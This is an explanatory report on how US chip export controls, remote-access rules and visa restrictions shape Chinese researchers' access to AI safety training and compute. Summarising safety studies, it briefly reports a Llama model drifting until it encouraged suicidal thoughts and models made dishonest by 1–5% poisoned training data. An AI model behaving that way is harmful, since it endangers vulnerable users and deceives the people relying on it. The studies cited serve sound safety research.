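# How US chip export controls and visa restrictions affect Chinese researchers' access to AI safety research and training

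## Chinese AI researchers, safety training and the two kinds of US restriction

The United States limits what Chinese researchers can do in advanced AI through export controls and visa restrictions. "Chinese researchers" here means citizens of the People's Republic of China who do AI research, wherever they live. Export controls restrict the goods, software and technical information that people and firms may send to China or share with Chinese citizens. Since 2022 they have covered the chips used to train the most capable AI models. Visa restrictions limit which Chinese citizens may enter the United States to study, train or work, and how long they may stay. US officials have defended these rules as protection against Chinese military use of American technology and theft of research, and have defended some visa rules as protection against competition for American jobs. AI safety research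 falls under the same rules as other AI research.

### What AI safety research is

AI safety research is technical and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, call a system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm, either because someone misuses it or because it malfunctions. Much of the technical work goes under four names:

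- alignment, which means getting a model to use its abilities in line with human intentions and values
- interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings and of why it gave a particular answer
- evaluation, or systematic testing of what a model can do and how it can fail
- safeguards, the protective measures that stop a system from doing harm

Researchers in China and the West describe AI safety research in much the same terms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) divides technical safety research into assessing risks, building systems that behave as specified, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. Four of the 14 steering committee members work at Tsinghua University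 in Beijing or at institutes in Shanghai.

Two projects from early 2026 give an idea of the daily work and of what it requires.

A language model can play many characters, and its developer trains it to answer as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked how firmly that training holds. They studied three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They told each model to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and put the same 240 questions to every character. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its internal layers, as it wrote, and averaged them to get one direction per character. They then subtracted the average across characters from the model's ordinary activations.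 This gave them a single direction, the "Assistant Axis", which they could use to measure how far a model had moved from its trained default.

The models moved away from the default when users were in emotional distress or asked the models about their own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the axis made harmful replies rarer without reducing the models' general ability.

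The study did not need a giant computing cluster. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it fits on two large data-centre chips. But Lu and colleagues also relied on closed US models, which run only on their developers' servers. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to help create the characters and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to judge whether replies were in character.

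*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports tests of 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, for dangerous behaviour. The tests covered hacking, manipulation of people and of other models, deception, AI agents that change their own behaviour as they gather memories and tools, and whether a model can copy itself to other machines. In the deception experiments, training a model on data with only 1–5% bad examples was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects.

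The study's authors all work in Shanghai, so they didn't need US visas for the research, but they needed access to US models because four of the five American models in the study are closed.

### How people enter the field

The usual route begins with a degree, often in computer science, mathematics or physics. A short safety programme follows. This is a fellowship, course or residency that trains people for AI safety research, usually with a mentor and a stipend. Many participants extend their stay to finish a project, then take a job at an AI company, government institute, non-profit laboratory or university. *The Assistant Axis* has five authors, two of whom list one such programme, MATS, among their affiliations. The other three work at Anthropic.

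The middle of this route is MATS, whose summer programme lasts 12 weeks and takes place in Berkeley, London or remotely, depending on the mentor's group (MATS, 2026). A fellow scopes a project with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute, writes a research plan, and presents a poster at a closing symposium. About three quarters of fellows then continue for six to twelve more months with full funding. This extension makes up around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme, so someone who can come only for the summer misses most of the training.

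About 80% of MATS alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. This figure overstates the programme's effect, because MATS selects people who already want such work and have some talent for it. It does show that employers find many of their recruits through MATS.

China produces a large share of the world's machine-learning talent. Burke (2021) noted in *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* that Chinese citizens on temporary visas had earned more US doctorates in computer science since 2000 than any other foreign nationality. However, the best-known AI safety programmes and employers cluster in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, so a graduate of a Chinese university who wants to join them has to cross a border early in the process.

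Papers and code move easily between the US and China, but what a mentor teaches in person is harder to share from a distance. Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, made this point about AI talent in general in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a Channel NewsAsia report. Li argued that elite researchers and executives may still find ways to move, while students and mid-career engineers may move less, and "what stops moving is the tacit layer". This is one analyst's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits AI safety, which trains newcomers by apprenticeship.

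### Export controls

An export control forbids anyone to send a listed item to certain countries, buyers or uses without a government licence. For civilian technology that also has military uses, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, decides on licences and enforces both. The duty falls mainly on the seller, so a chipmaker breaks the rules if it ships a controlled chip to a Chinese university without a licence. For researchers, the controls limit compute, the processing power available to train, run or study models.

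The controls also cover knowledge. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* define "technology" as the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a company in California shows such information to a Chinese engineer in its office, the law counts this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export".

This rule does not cover most academic work. BIS excludes published material and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. A safety paper that a university group intends to publish will generally qualify. Unpublished technology inside an AI company may not qualify, and some of the most sought-after safety jobs are at these companies.

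### Visas and permission to work

A visa restriction governs people. Congress defines the visa classes, State Department officers at consulates issue the visas, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides on what terms a visitor may stay and work. The president can also suspend the entry of whole groups by proclamation. Three classes matter most for researchers:

- The F-1 visa is for students. By statute, as DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) recalls, it admits people who come "temporarily and solely" to pursue a full course of study.
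- The J-1 visa is for exchange visitors, including visiting doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, whom an approved host sponsors.
- The H-1B visa is for skilled workers. An employer has to petition for a named person, and the job has to call for a specialised degree.

Optional Practical Training (OPT), the step between study and an H-1B job, lets F-1 students take work directly related to their main subject. A student may receive up to 12 months at each level of education, according to the department's announcement, *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) can add 24 months, for a total of 36. According to Brooklyn College's *STEM Extension Optional Practical Training (OPT) for F-1 Students*, the school must recommend the extension, US Citizenship and Immigration Services must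 authorise it, and the employer must take part in E-Verify, the federal system for checking the right to work.

The length of OPT can affect whether a graduate is able to start a safety career. A 12-week fellowship with a 12-month extension takes almost 15 months, which is longer than ordinary OPT but well within the STEM period. A computer science graduate could in principle complete the training and still have time to look for an employer willing to file an H-1B petition, while a philosophy or public policy graduate would run out of OPT before finishing the training.

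### Three groups of researchers

The same rule can stop one Chinese-born researcher and leave another untouched. What counts is citizenship, residence and immigration status.

| | Computing hardware | Controlled technical information | US visa rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizens based in China | Export controls limit what their institutions can buy or rent | Ordinary export rules apply to anything sent to them | They need a visa before any training or job in the US |
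| Chinese citizens in the US on a visa | They can work on machines that never leave the country | Deemed-export rules apply | Rules apply again at each change of course, job or status |
| Chinese-born people with US permanent residence or citizenship | Same as for other US residents | Deemed-export rules do not apply | They need no visa to live and work in the US |

The visa rules therefore matter a great deal to a doctoral student from Shanghai at a Californian university, while the chip controls hardly matter. A former classmate who stayed in Shanghai deals with the chip controls every day, but with the visa rules only when a fellowship or conference abroad comes up.

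The third row depends on whom BIS's deemed-export rules cover. They apply to students, scholars and researchers from abroad, but exempt US citizens, permanent residents ("green card" holders), and refugees or asylum holders with protected status. People who are covered do not always need a licence, since much technology requires none. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), a release of technology counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A Chinese citizen who has since gained permanent residence in Britain would count as British for this purpose.

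Many statistics on AI talent combine all three groups because they classify people by country of birth or first degree. Someone who naturalised in 2010 is counted with someone who has never obtained a US visa. US rules treat green-card holders much like US citizens, but they remain Chinese citizens, and Chinese law applies to them when they return to China.

### From 2020 to 2026

The US introduced its current restrictions in stages. In May 2020, Proclamation 10043 suspended visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion". In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. In 2025, the State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, and the president imposed a $100,000 payment requirement on many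 new H-1B petitions.

Both kinds of restriction changed faster in 2026. In June the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By 1 July the Commerce Department was ready to lift those controls, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). Also in July, DHS replaced open-ended stays for foreign students and exchange visitors with fixed terms (Law360, *DHS Finalizes Fixed Admission Terms For Foreign Students*).

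In October DHS proposed a fee of $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. Dozens of colleges objected that they could not pay (Alonso, *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions*, 2026), and in mid-November the fee was still a proposal. On 15 November BIS (2026) announced a rule to control remote access to advanced chips in data centres outside China, and it took effect four days later. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

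### How the limits combine

US rules are only some of the obstacles to a Chinese researcher's career in AI safety. For example, a master's graduate in Beijing might want to repeat the *Assistant Axis* experiments on a much larger model and then join a mentor in Berkeley. The available chips and models limit which experiments the graduate can run, and a consular officer decides whether the graduate can get a visa to work in the US. The mentoring programme has its own conditions, which may concern nationality, location or the right to work, and it has to choose this applicant over many others. Some Chinese AI staff also need exit approval from the authorities or an employer before travelling abroad.

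A refusal at any of these points would end the plan, so relaxing one rule may not help someone whom another rule still blocks. An easier US visa will not help if the graduate's employer refuses to approve the trip. A remote place on the programme would remove the need for a visa and travel, but the programme's conditions and the limits on chips and models would still apply.

If few fellows in Berkeley come from Chinese universities, it is hard to establish whether visa rules are the cause. The number would also be low if Chinese employers refused permission to travel, if programmes turned applicants away, or if graduates never applied because they expected a refusal or had a good offer in Shanghai.

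## What the chip controls leave for safety research in China

Training or running an AI model takes specialised chips, and most researchers use chips from the American company Nvidia. US export controls limit which of these chips a university or company in China can buy. Since November 2026 they also limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent in other countries. How much the controls restrict a safety researcher depends on the experiment. One desktop graphics card is enough to study a small model's answers, but a group may need thousands of data-centre chips to study how dangerous behaviour arises during the training of a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time.

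### How a chip comes under control

The licence test rests mainly on how fast a chip does arithmetic. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule from October 2023 that set the present thresholds, uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula includes a 2 to count both steps. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Data sheets usually count the two steps separately already, so in practice the calculation is the advertised trillions of operations per second times the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The formula excludes the doubled speed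 that Nvidia also advertises for calculations that skip zeros.

The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. This measure stops buyers from avoiding the TPP limit by combining many small but efficient chips.

A chip designed or marketed for data centres needs a licence for China if it meets either of these conditions:

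- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more

Exporters could sell chips in a band below this limit to China after notifying BIS. The band starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

The table shows how the test applies to four Nvidia chips in their most powerful server versions. The speeds are for 16-bit numbers, and the H20's density assumes it has the same silicon area as the H100.

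| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory | Memory speed | Result under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.0 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | Licence needed |
| H100 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | Licence needed |
| H200 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | Licence needed |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Below both bands |

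Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, and its TPP is 32 below the level at which the weaker band would apply. The H20 calculates at about 15% of the H100's speed, but it has more memory and reads from it faster. When a model generates text for a single user, the chip spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so arithmetic speed matters less. The H20 is therefore poor for training large models but quite good for running them, which is much of the work in evaluation and interpretability.

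### From the 2022 rule to the H200 licences

The October 2022 controls left a large gap. A chip needed a licence only if it scored 4,800 or more for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or faster. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could buy them for about a year. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) recounts that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, used H800s for its V3 and R1 systems.

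In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange condition, which brought both chips under export control. It also extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. After the 2025 changes, exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied to those subsidiaries, and on 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). "D:5" is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

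The next round, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024), restricted high-bandwidth memory, among other things. This stacked memory feeds data to AI processors, and leading AI chips depend on it, so the rule also hinders Chinese firms that want to build substitutes for Nvidia's products.

On 13 January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published much wider export controls. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, and another for the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS did not formally remove most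 of it until November 2026. The framework would have changed little for chip buyers in China, who already needed a licence.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would now need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and the company took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory. In July the government said it would grant licences. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, so the US reversal did not by itself restore supply.

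In December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS now decides those applications case by case. The H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

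The licence conditions cap shipments of a chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States. An independent laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves the country, and the buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places. A Chinese university group that rents time on licensed H200s from a cloud company in Shanghai could therefore end up on a list that American officials examine.

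Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that this change reduces the best controlled chip's advantage from 23.6 times the power of the best uncontrolled chip to 3.54 times. Both ratios are consistent with comparing a leading chip with a TPP of about 56,000 first to the H20 and then to the H200. They reflect which chips an exporter may hope to sell and don't measure how many a laboratory in China receives.

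The gap will also widen again if the limits do not change. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, the ratio would grow from 3.54 back to 23.6 in just under four years.

### Renting chips abroad after 19 November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was barred from buying. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre operator in Malaysia could buy thousands of H100s and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

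BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a "significant" volume of compute to customers that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent company headquartered there. BIS decides on applications case by case. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS implies that some earlier arrangements were already unlawful, but Morrison Foerster calls its assertions on this point contestable.

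"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance). An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, or about 214 chips that score 56,000 each. A safety group that rents eight H100s uses 126,656 TPP, roughly 1% of the threshold.

However, the rule may still affect small customers. The threshold applies to a whole data centre, or to several that are linked and work as one, and it appears to count all of the centre's Chinese customers together. A group renting eight chips could therefore be using a centre that a large Chinese developer has already pushed over the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could also decide that a few small Chinese accounts are not worth the paperwork and close them. The rule is too new for anyone to know how often this happens.

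It remains unclear whether the rule covers customers that are universities or non-profits. BIS's summary refers to "companies" headquartered in China, as does Morrison Foerster, but BIS's more detailed explanation refers to an "entity", as does Wiley. A Chinese university is an entity headquartered in China, but few people would call it a company. It is safer for a data centre to assume that the rule covers universities and non-profit institutes. An individual has no headquarters, so someone who rents chips in their own name seems to fall outside the rule, unless they are acting for an institution that it covers.

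The test does not depend on citizenship. A Chinese doctoral student at a university in Singapore who uses that university's cluster is using a Singaporean institution's compute. The same rule may still affect the student, because exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

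BIS exempts one use of rented compute from the remote-access control: commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Its reason is that they do not pose the same threat to national security. BIS mentions no exemption for safety research.

The rule also seems not to cover chips that an American cloud company runs inside the United States, since BIS says the rule targets overseas data centres and no export takes place. The company could still refuse customers in China, and access to US developers' closed models is a separate question.

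### What different safety work needs

The cheapest safety research consists of writing prompts and studying the answers. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, and the researcher pays for each answer. To run an open-weight model, the researcher needs enough memory to hold its parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a gaming card such as Nvidia's 24-gigabyte RTX 4090. The 2023 rule also restricted this card, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, for China.

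The strongest open models are much larger. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters stored at one byte each, so its parameters take up about 671 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100s, which are banned from export to China, has only 640 gigabytes of memory. Eight H20s, which Nvidia weakened for China, have 768 gigabytes and can hold the model, as can eight H200s, which have 1,128.

Interpretability research often takes little more computing power than prompting, because the researcher runs the model and records what happens inside. The *Assistant Axis* study by Lu and colleagues used 66,000 combinations of characters and questions. Repeating it with one 300-token answer per combination would produce about 20 million tokens (short pieces of words). Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need 2.8 × 10^18 operations.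 Text generation uses chips inefficiently, but even at 5% of peak speed this would take about 16 hours of H100 time, split across two chips because the model does not fit on one.

Some interpretability work requires far more compute. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. The models they were trained on had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, but training all the autoencoders took more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind released the autoencoders, so a student in Wuhan can use them without training them again.

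Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, lies in between. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or about 30 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. Memory is the harder problem, because ordinary training stores about 16 bytes per parameter, or more than 1,100 gigabytes for a model this size. Most academic groups avoid this by using parameter-efficient methods, which change only a small set of added parameters and fit on one server.

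The most direct way to test whether a change in training data makes a frontier model less deceptive is to train the model twice, with and without the change. Only a few companies and state-backed laboratories anywhere in the world can pay for that. Academic researchers usually run the test on smaller models and hope that the result carries over.

### What $24,000 buys

The safety programme MATS offers a compute budget of $24,000. Rental prices vary with the chip, contract length and demand, so the table gives the result for three illustrative prices.

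| Price per H100-hour | Chip-hours for $24,000 | Weeks on eight chips, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 12,000 | 8.9 |
| $3 | 8,000 | 6.0 |
| $4 | 6,000 | 4.5 |

Even at $4, a fellow could run an eight-chip server for more than a third of a 12-week programme. Few would use that much, since they spend much of their time writing code and reading results.

At the middle price and 40% of peak speed, the budget pays for about 1.1 × 10^22 operations. Repeating the *Assistant Axis* answers would cost less than $100 on the assumptions above, and the fine-tuning run about $90, so a fellow could afford hundreds of such runs. But *Gemma Scope* would take more than five times the budget, and training a model at the AI Diffusion Framework's threshold of 10^26 operations would take almost 9,000 times the budget.

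The same training would take about 6.7 times as many chip-hours on H20s, because the chip calculates that much more slowly. A fine-tuning run of 30 chip-hours would take 200, or about a day on eight chips. That is an inconvenience for a single run but a serious obstacle for a project that needs several hundred.

### Compute within reach in China

A researcher based in China has several possible sources of compute. The export rules affect each of them differently.

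The controls restrict new sales but do not require anyone to give up chips they lawfully own, so a university department that bought A100s before October 2022, or A800s in the year after, can keep using them. These chips are ageing, but the 80-gigabyte versions still handle most of the interpretability and fine-tuning work described above. A group that did not buy these chips in time has to share or rent hardware, or use gaming cards.

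State-backed laboratories have far more computing power than university groups. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen trained the 200-billion-parameter model PanGu-α in 2021 on 2,048 Ascend 910 processors, which the Chinese company Huawei designs. A safety researcher at such a laboratory can attempt work that a university group cannot. There is no public information on how much computing time the laboratories give to outside researchers or to safety projects.

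Researchers in China can buy domestic chips such as the Ascend series without a US licence, but most of the common interpretability software was written for Nvidia chips. Huawei supplies an adapter for PyTorch, the standard programming library in the field, but users still have to find and fix the parts that break. This is harder for a small group than for a company with a team of engineers. US rules also limit the supply of domestic chips. The 2024 controls restrict the memory these chips need, and the November 2026 rule leaves Chinese chip designers fewer ways to have advanced chips made abroad. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could breach US rules, which may worry a foreign co-author.

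Imports of H20s and H200s depend on US licences and on the attitude of Chinese regulators. The conditions on H200 sales suit large buyers that can screen customers and document how the chips are used. A university group is more likely to rent these chips from a cloud company than to own them.

Cloud rental inside China was cheap in early 2025. *China Built Hundreds of AI Data Centers to Catch the AI Boom* (Caiwei Chen, MIT Technology Review, 2025) reported that many new data centres stood idle and that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000 (then a little over $10,000). At that price, $24,000 would have rented a server for about ten weeks, longer than at any price in the table above. Exporting H100s to China had required a licence since October 2022, so at least some of these chips had probably entered in breach of the controls. Prices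 may well have changed since, but the article is evidence that, for a time, a Chinese researcher with money could rent chips that the controls were meant to keep out.

Many academics do not have that money, whatever country they work in. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about their compute, and two thirds rated their satisfaction with it at three or less out of five. The paper also estimated that academics could reproduce Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days on four chips, compared with three days on 64 chips for the original training.

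The survey is too small to compare countries, and its respondents were not specifically safety researchers. No published survey appears to cover how many chips AI safety groups in China have, how long they wait for compute, or which projects they gave up for lack of it. The general shortage of compute among academics still matters for judging the export controls, because a group in Hangzhou with eight old chips may be no worse off than a group in Ohio, and lifting the controls would not increase the Hangzhou group's budget.

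### How researchers and firms adapted

Jin and colleagues compared publications before and after the October 2022 controls and found that China's relative emphasis grew in several fields that save compute: parameter-efficient fine-tuning, model compression, more efficient ways of running models, and AI on small devices. Safety researchers can use most of these methods directly, since compression and efficient fine-tuning let them study larger models on the same server.

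Jin and colleagues also counted "forks" on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Forks are copies of a project that developers make to use or change it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around new export controls on compute. The researchers interpret this as a move towards AI that people can run locally when access to foreign technology becomes uncertain.

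This evidence is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of the controls. The October 2022 rule came a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, which changed AI research everywhere. Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to publish open models, and the government had promoted open-source software since well before 2022. Forks are evidence of interest in a project, but not of whether the developer lacked chips. Jin and colleagues themselves describe the patterns as "associated with" US policy.

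The growth of open models is clear. Jin and colleagues report that Alibaba released over 100 downloadable models in the Qwen 2.5 family alone in 2024. They found that researchers in China and the United States used Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that the best versions fine-tuned by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat official releases of the same size, with the largest gains among small models. A group with one server can therefore do useful work on small models, although improving a model's benchmark score doesn't necessarily make it safer.

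### Whether a shortage of compute holds safety work back

A common claim is that a lack of chips holds back Chinese safety research. This seems to conflict with another common claim, that most safety work needs little compute and that China's own open-weight models give researchers plenty to study.

The calculations above favour the second claim for much of the field. A student can learn interpretability on a gaming graphics card. A group with eight data-centre chips can evaluate large open models, repeat many published experiments and fine-tune models to see how bad behaviour spreads. American researchers doing this kind of work use similar tools and often choose the same models, as Lu and colleagues did with Qwen.

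Some direct evidence also comes from China, where Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran their tests and deception experiments under the chip controls. But the laboratory is among the best equipped in the country, so its output is weak evidence of what a university group without such backing can do. Published papers also cannot show which experiments researchers dropped for lack of chips.

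The first claim is stronger for work that involves training. Studying how a dangerous tendency develops requires training a model, or at least having copies saved at different stages of its training, and developers of open-weight models usually publish only the finished parameters. Repeating a training run with one change, at several model sizes to see whether the effect grows, can take hundreds of times as much compute as studying a finished model. Chinese groups outside the large laboratories and companies are mostly shut out of this work. So are most university groups in the United States, but an American researcher can join a frontier company, which for a Chinese researcher usually means emigrating.

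The shortage gets worse as the best open-weight models grow, because fewer of them fit on a single server. Groups that cannot add memory fall back on smaller or older models. They can still publish, but safety findings from a small model may not hold for a large one, and the models they can run become less and less relevant to the risks they study.

The chip controls probably do little to stop a Chinese researcher from entering the field. They do more to limit what the researcher can study later, especially training and the largest models. This judgement is based on the cost of typical experiments. A survey asking Chinese safety groups what experiments they run and what they have had to give up would be a better basis.

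Companies differ because their safety teams compete for chips with colleagues who train and sell models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a large amount of compute to next-generation research, Bloomberg reported. If long-term research gets less compute as a result, safety research may too, since it brings in even less revenue in the short run. However, Lin was not talking about safety, and any technical lead who wants more chips might make the same comparison.

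A larger supply of chips would not necessarily help safety teams. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give 20% of the compute it had secured to its team for aligning superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", even though OpenAI had far better access to chips than any Chinese company. A company's priorities can therefore leave a safety team short of compute even without export controls, and a Chinese firm that obtained more H200s might use them all for its next model. No major Chinese developer appears to publish the share of compute that its safety staff receive, so outsiders cannot check whether that share fell after 2022.

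## How export and sanctions law reaches people, models and conferences

A Chinese researcher who moves to a laboratory in California no longer has much trouble getting chips. But US law treats some conversations as exports, so the export rules can still limit what colleagues may share with the researcher. In June 2026 the US government went further and, for 18 days, required a licence before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's AI models. Companies and conferences have also set their own limits, some stricter than the law requires.

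### When sharing information counts as an export

A deemed export needs a licence only if four conditions hold:

1. The information is "technology" or source code. University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* gives blueprints, formulae and manuals as examples, but also skill training and working knowledge, so a mentor's spoken advice can count.
2. The export rules require a licence to send that information to the country in question. They do for the technology behind advanced chips, but not for much ordinary commercial software.
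3. Someone releases the information. According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, this happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or when people exchange it in speech or writing.
4. The recipient is a foreign person whose latest citizenship or permanent residence is in the country in question.

For example, a Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley can run experiments on a server with H200s, because using a chip does not reveal how to make one. If a chip designer showed the student unpublished design files, that would probably be an export to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's wording of the rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. A company therefore has more freedom to let a foreign colleague in the US run a program than to show them its source code.

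The deemed export rule does not apply to permanent residents because the regulations group them with US citizens. The rule is based on the idea that people may take what they learn home, and a green-card holder's legal home is the United States. A Chinese engineer stops being a "foreign person" on the day permanent residence begins, even if the engineer's job and ties to China stay the same.

Military technology comes under a stricter set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that ITAR treats a release as an export to every country where the recipient holds or has ever held citizenship. A Chinese-born researcher who became Canadian is therefore Canadian under the ordinary rules, but both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR.

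An employer petitioning for certain work visas must certify whether the foreign recruit will need an export licence, according to New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*.

### Published work, teaching and fundamental research

The exclusion for published information also covers some work before it comes out. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2018), "published" includes work that a researcher submits to the organisers of an open conference or sends to others doing fundamental research. The researcher must intend the work to become public if the organisers accept it. A Chinese co-author can therefore read a draft before the paper is released.

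Teaching is also exempt if it is part of a course listed in a university's catalogue or the associated teaching laboratory. A Chinese student can therefore take a Stanford course on AI alignment without a licence. Most safety programmes are not universities, so they have to rely on the exclusions for published work and fundamental research.

Research that its authors intend to publish counts as fundamental even if every journal rejects it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory in California, tells its staff that a project loses the fundamental research exclusion if they let a sponsor approve publication or accept limits on the citizenship of team members. A sponsor who insists on keeping Chinese citizens off a project may therefore bring it under export rules that would not otherwise have applied.

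A university study similar to *The Assistant Axis* would meet these conditions, so a Chinese citizen could work on it without a licence.

However, the exclusion covers the results of research, not the materials used in it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* states that controlled technology released to conduct the research remains subject to the rules. If a company lends a university group confidential chip documentation, the documentation is still controlled even though the group's paper may be exempt.

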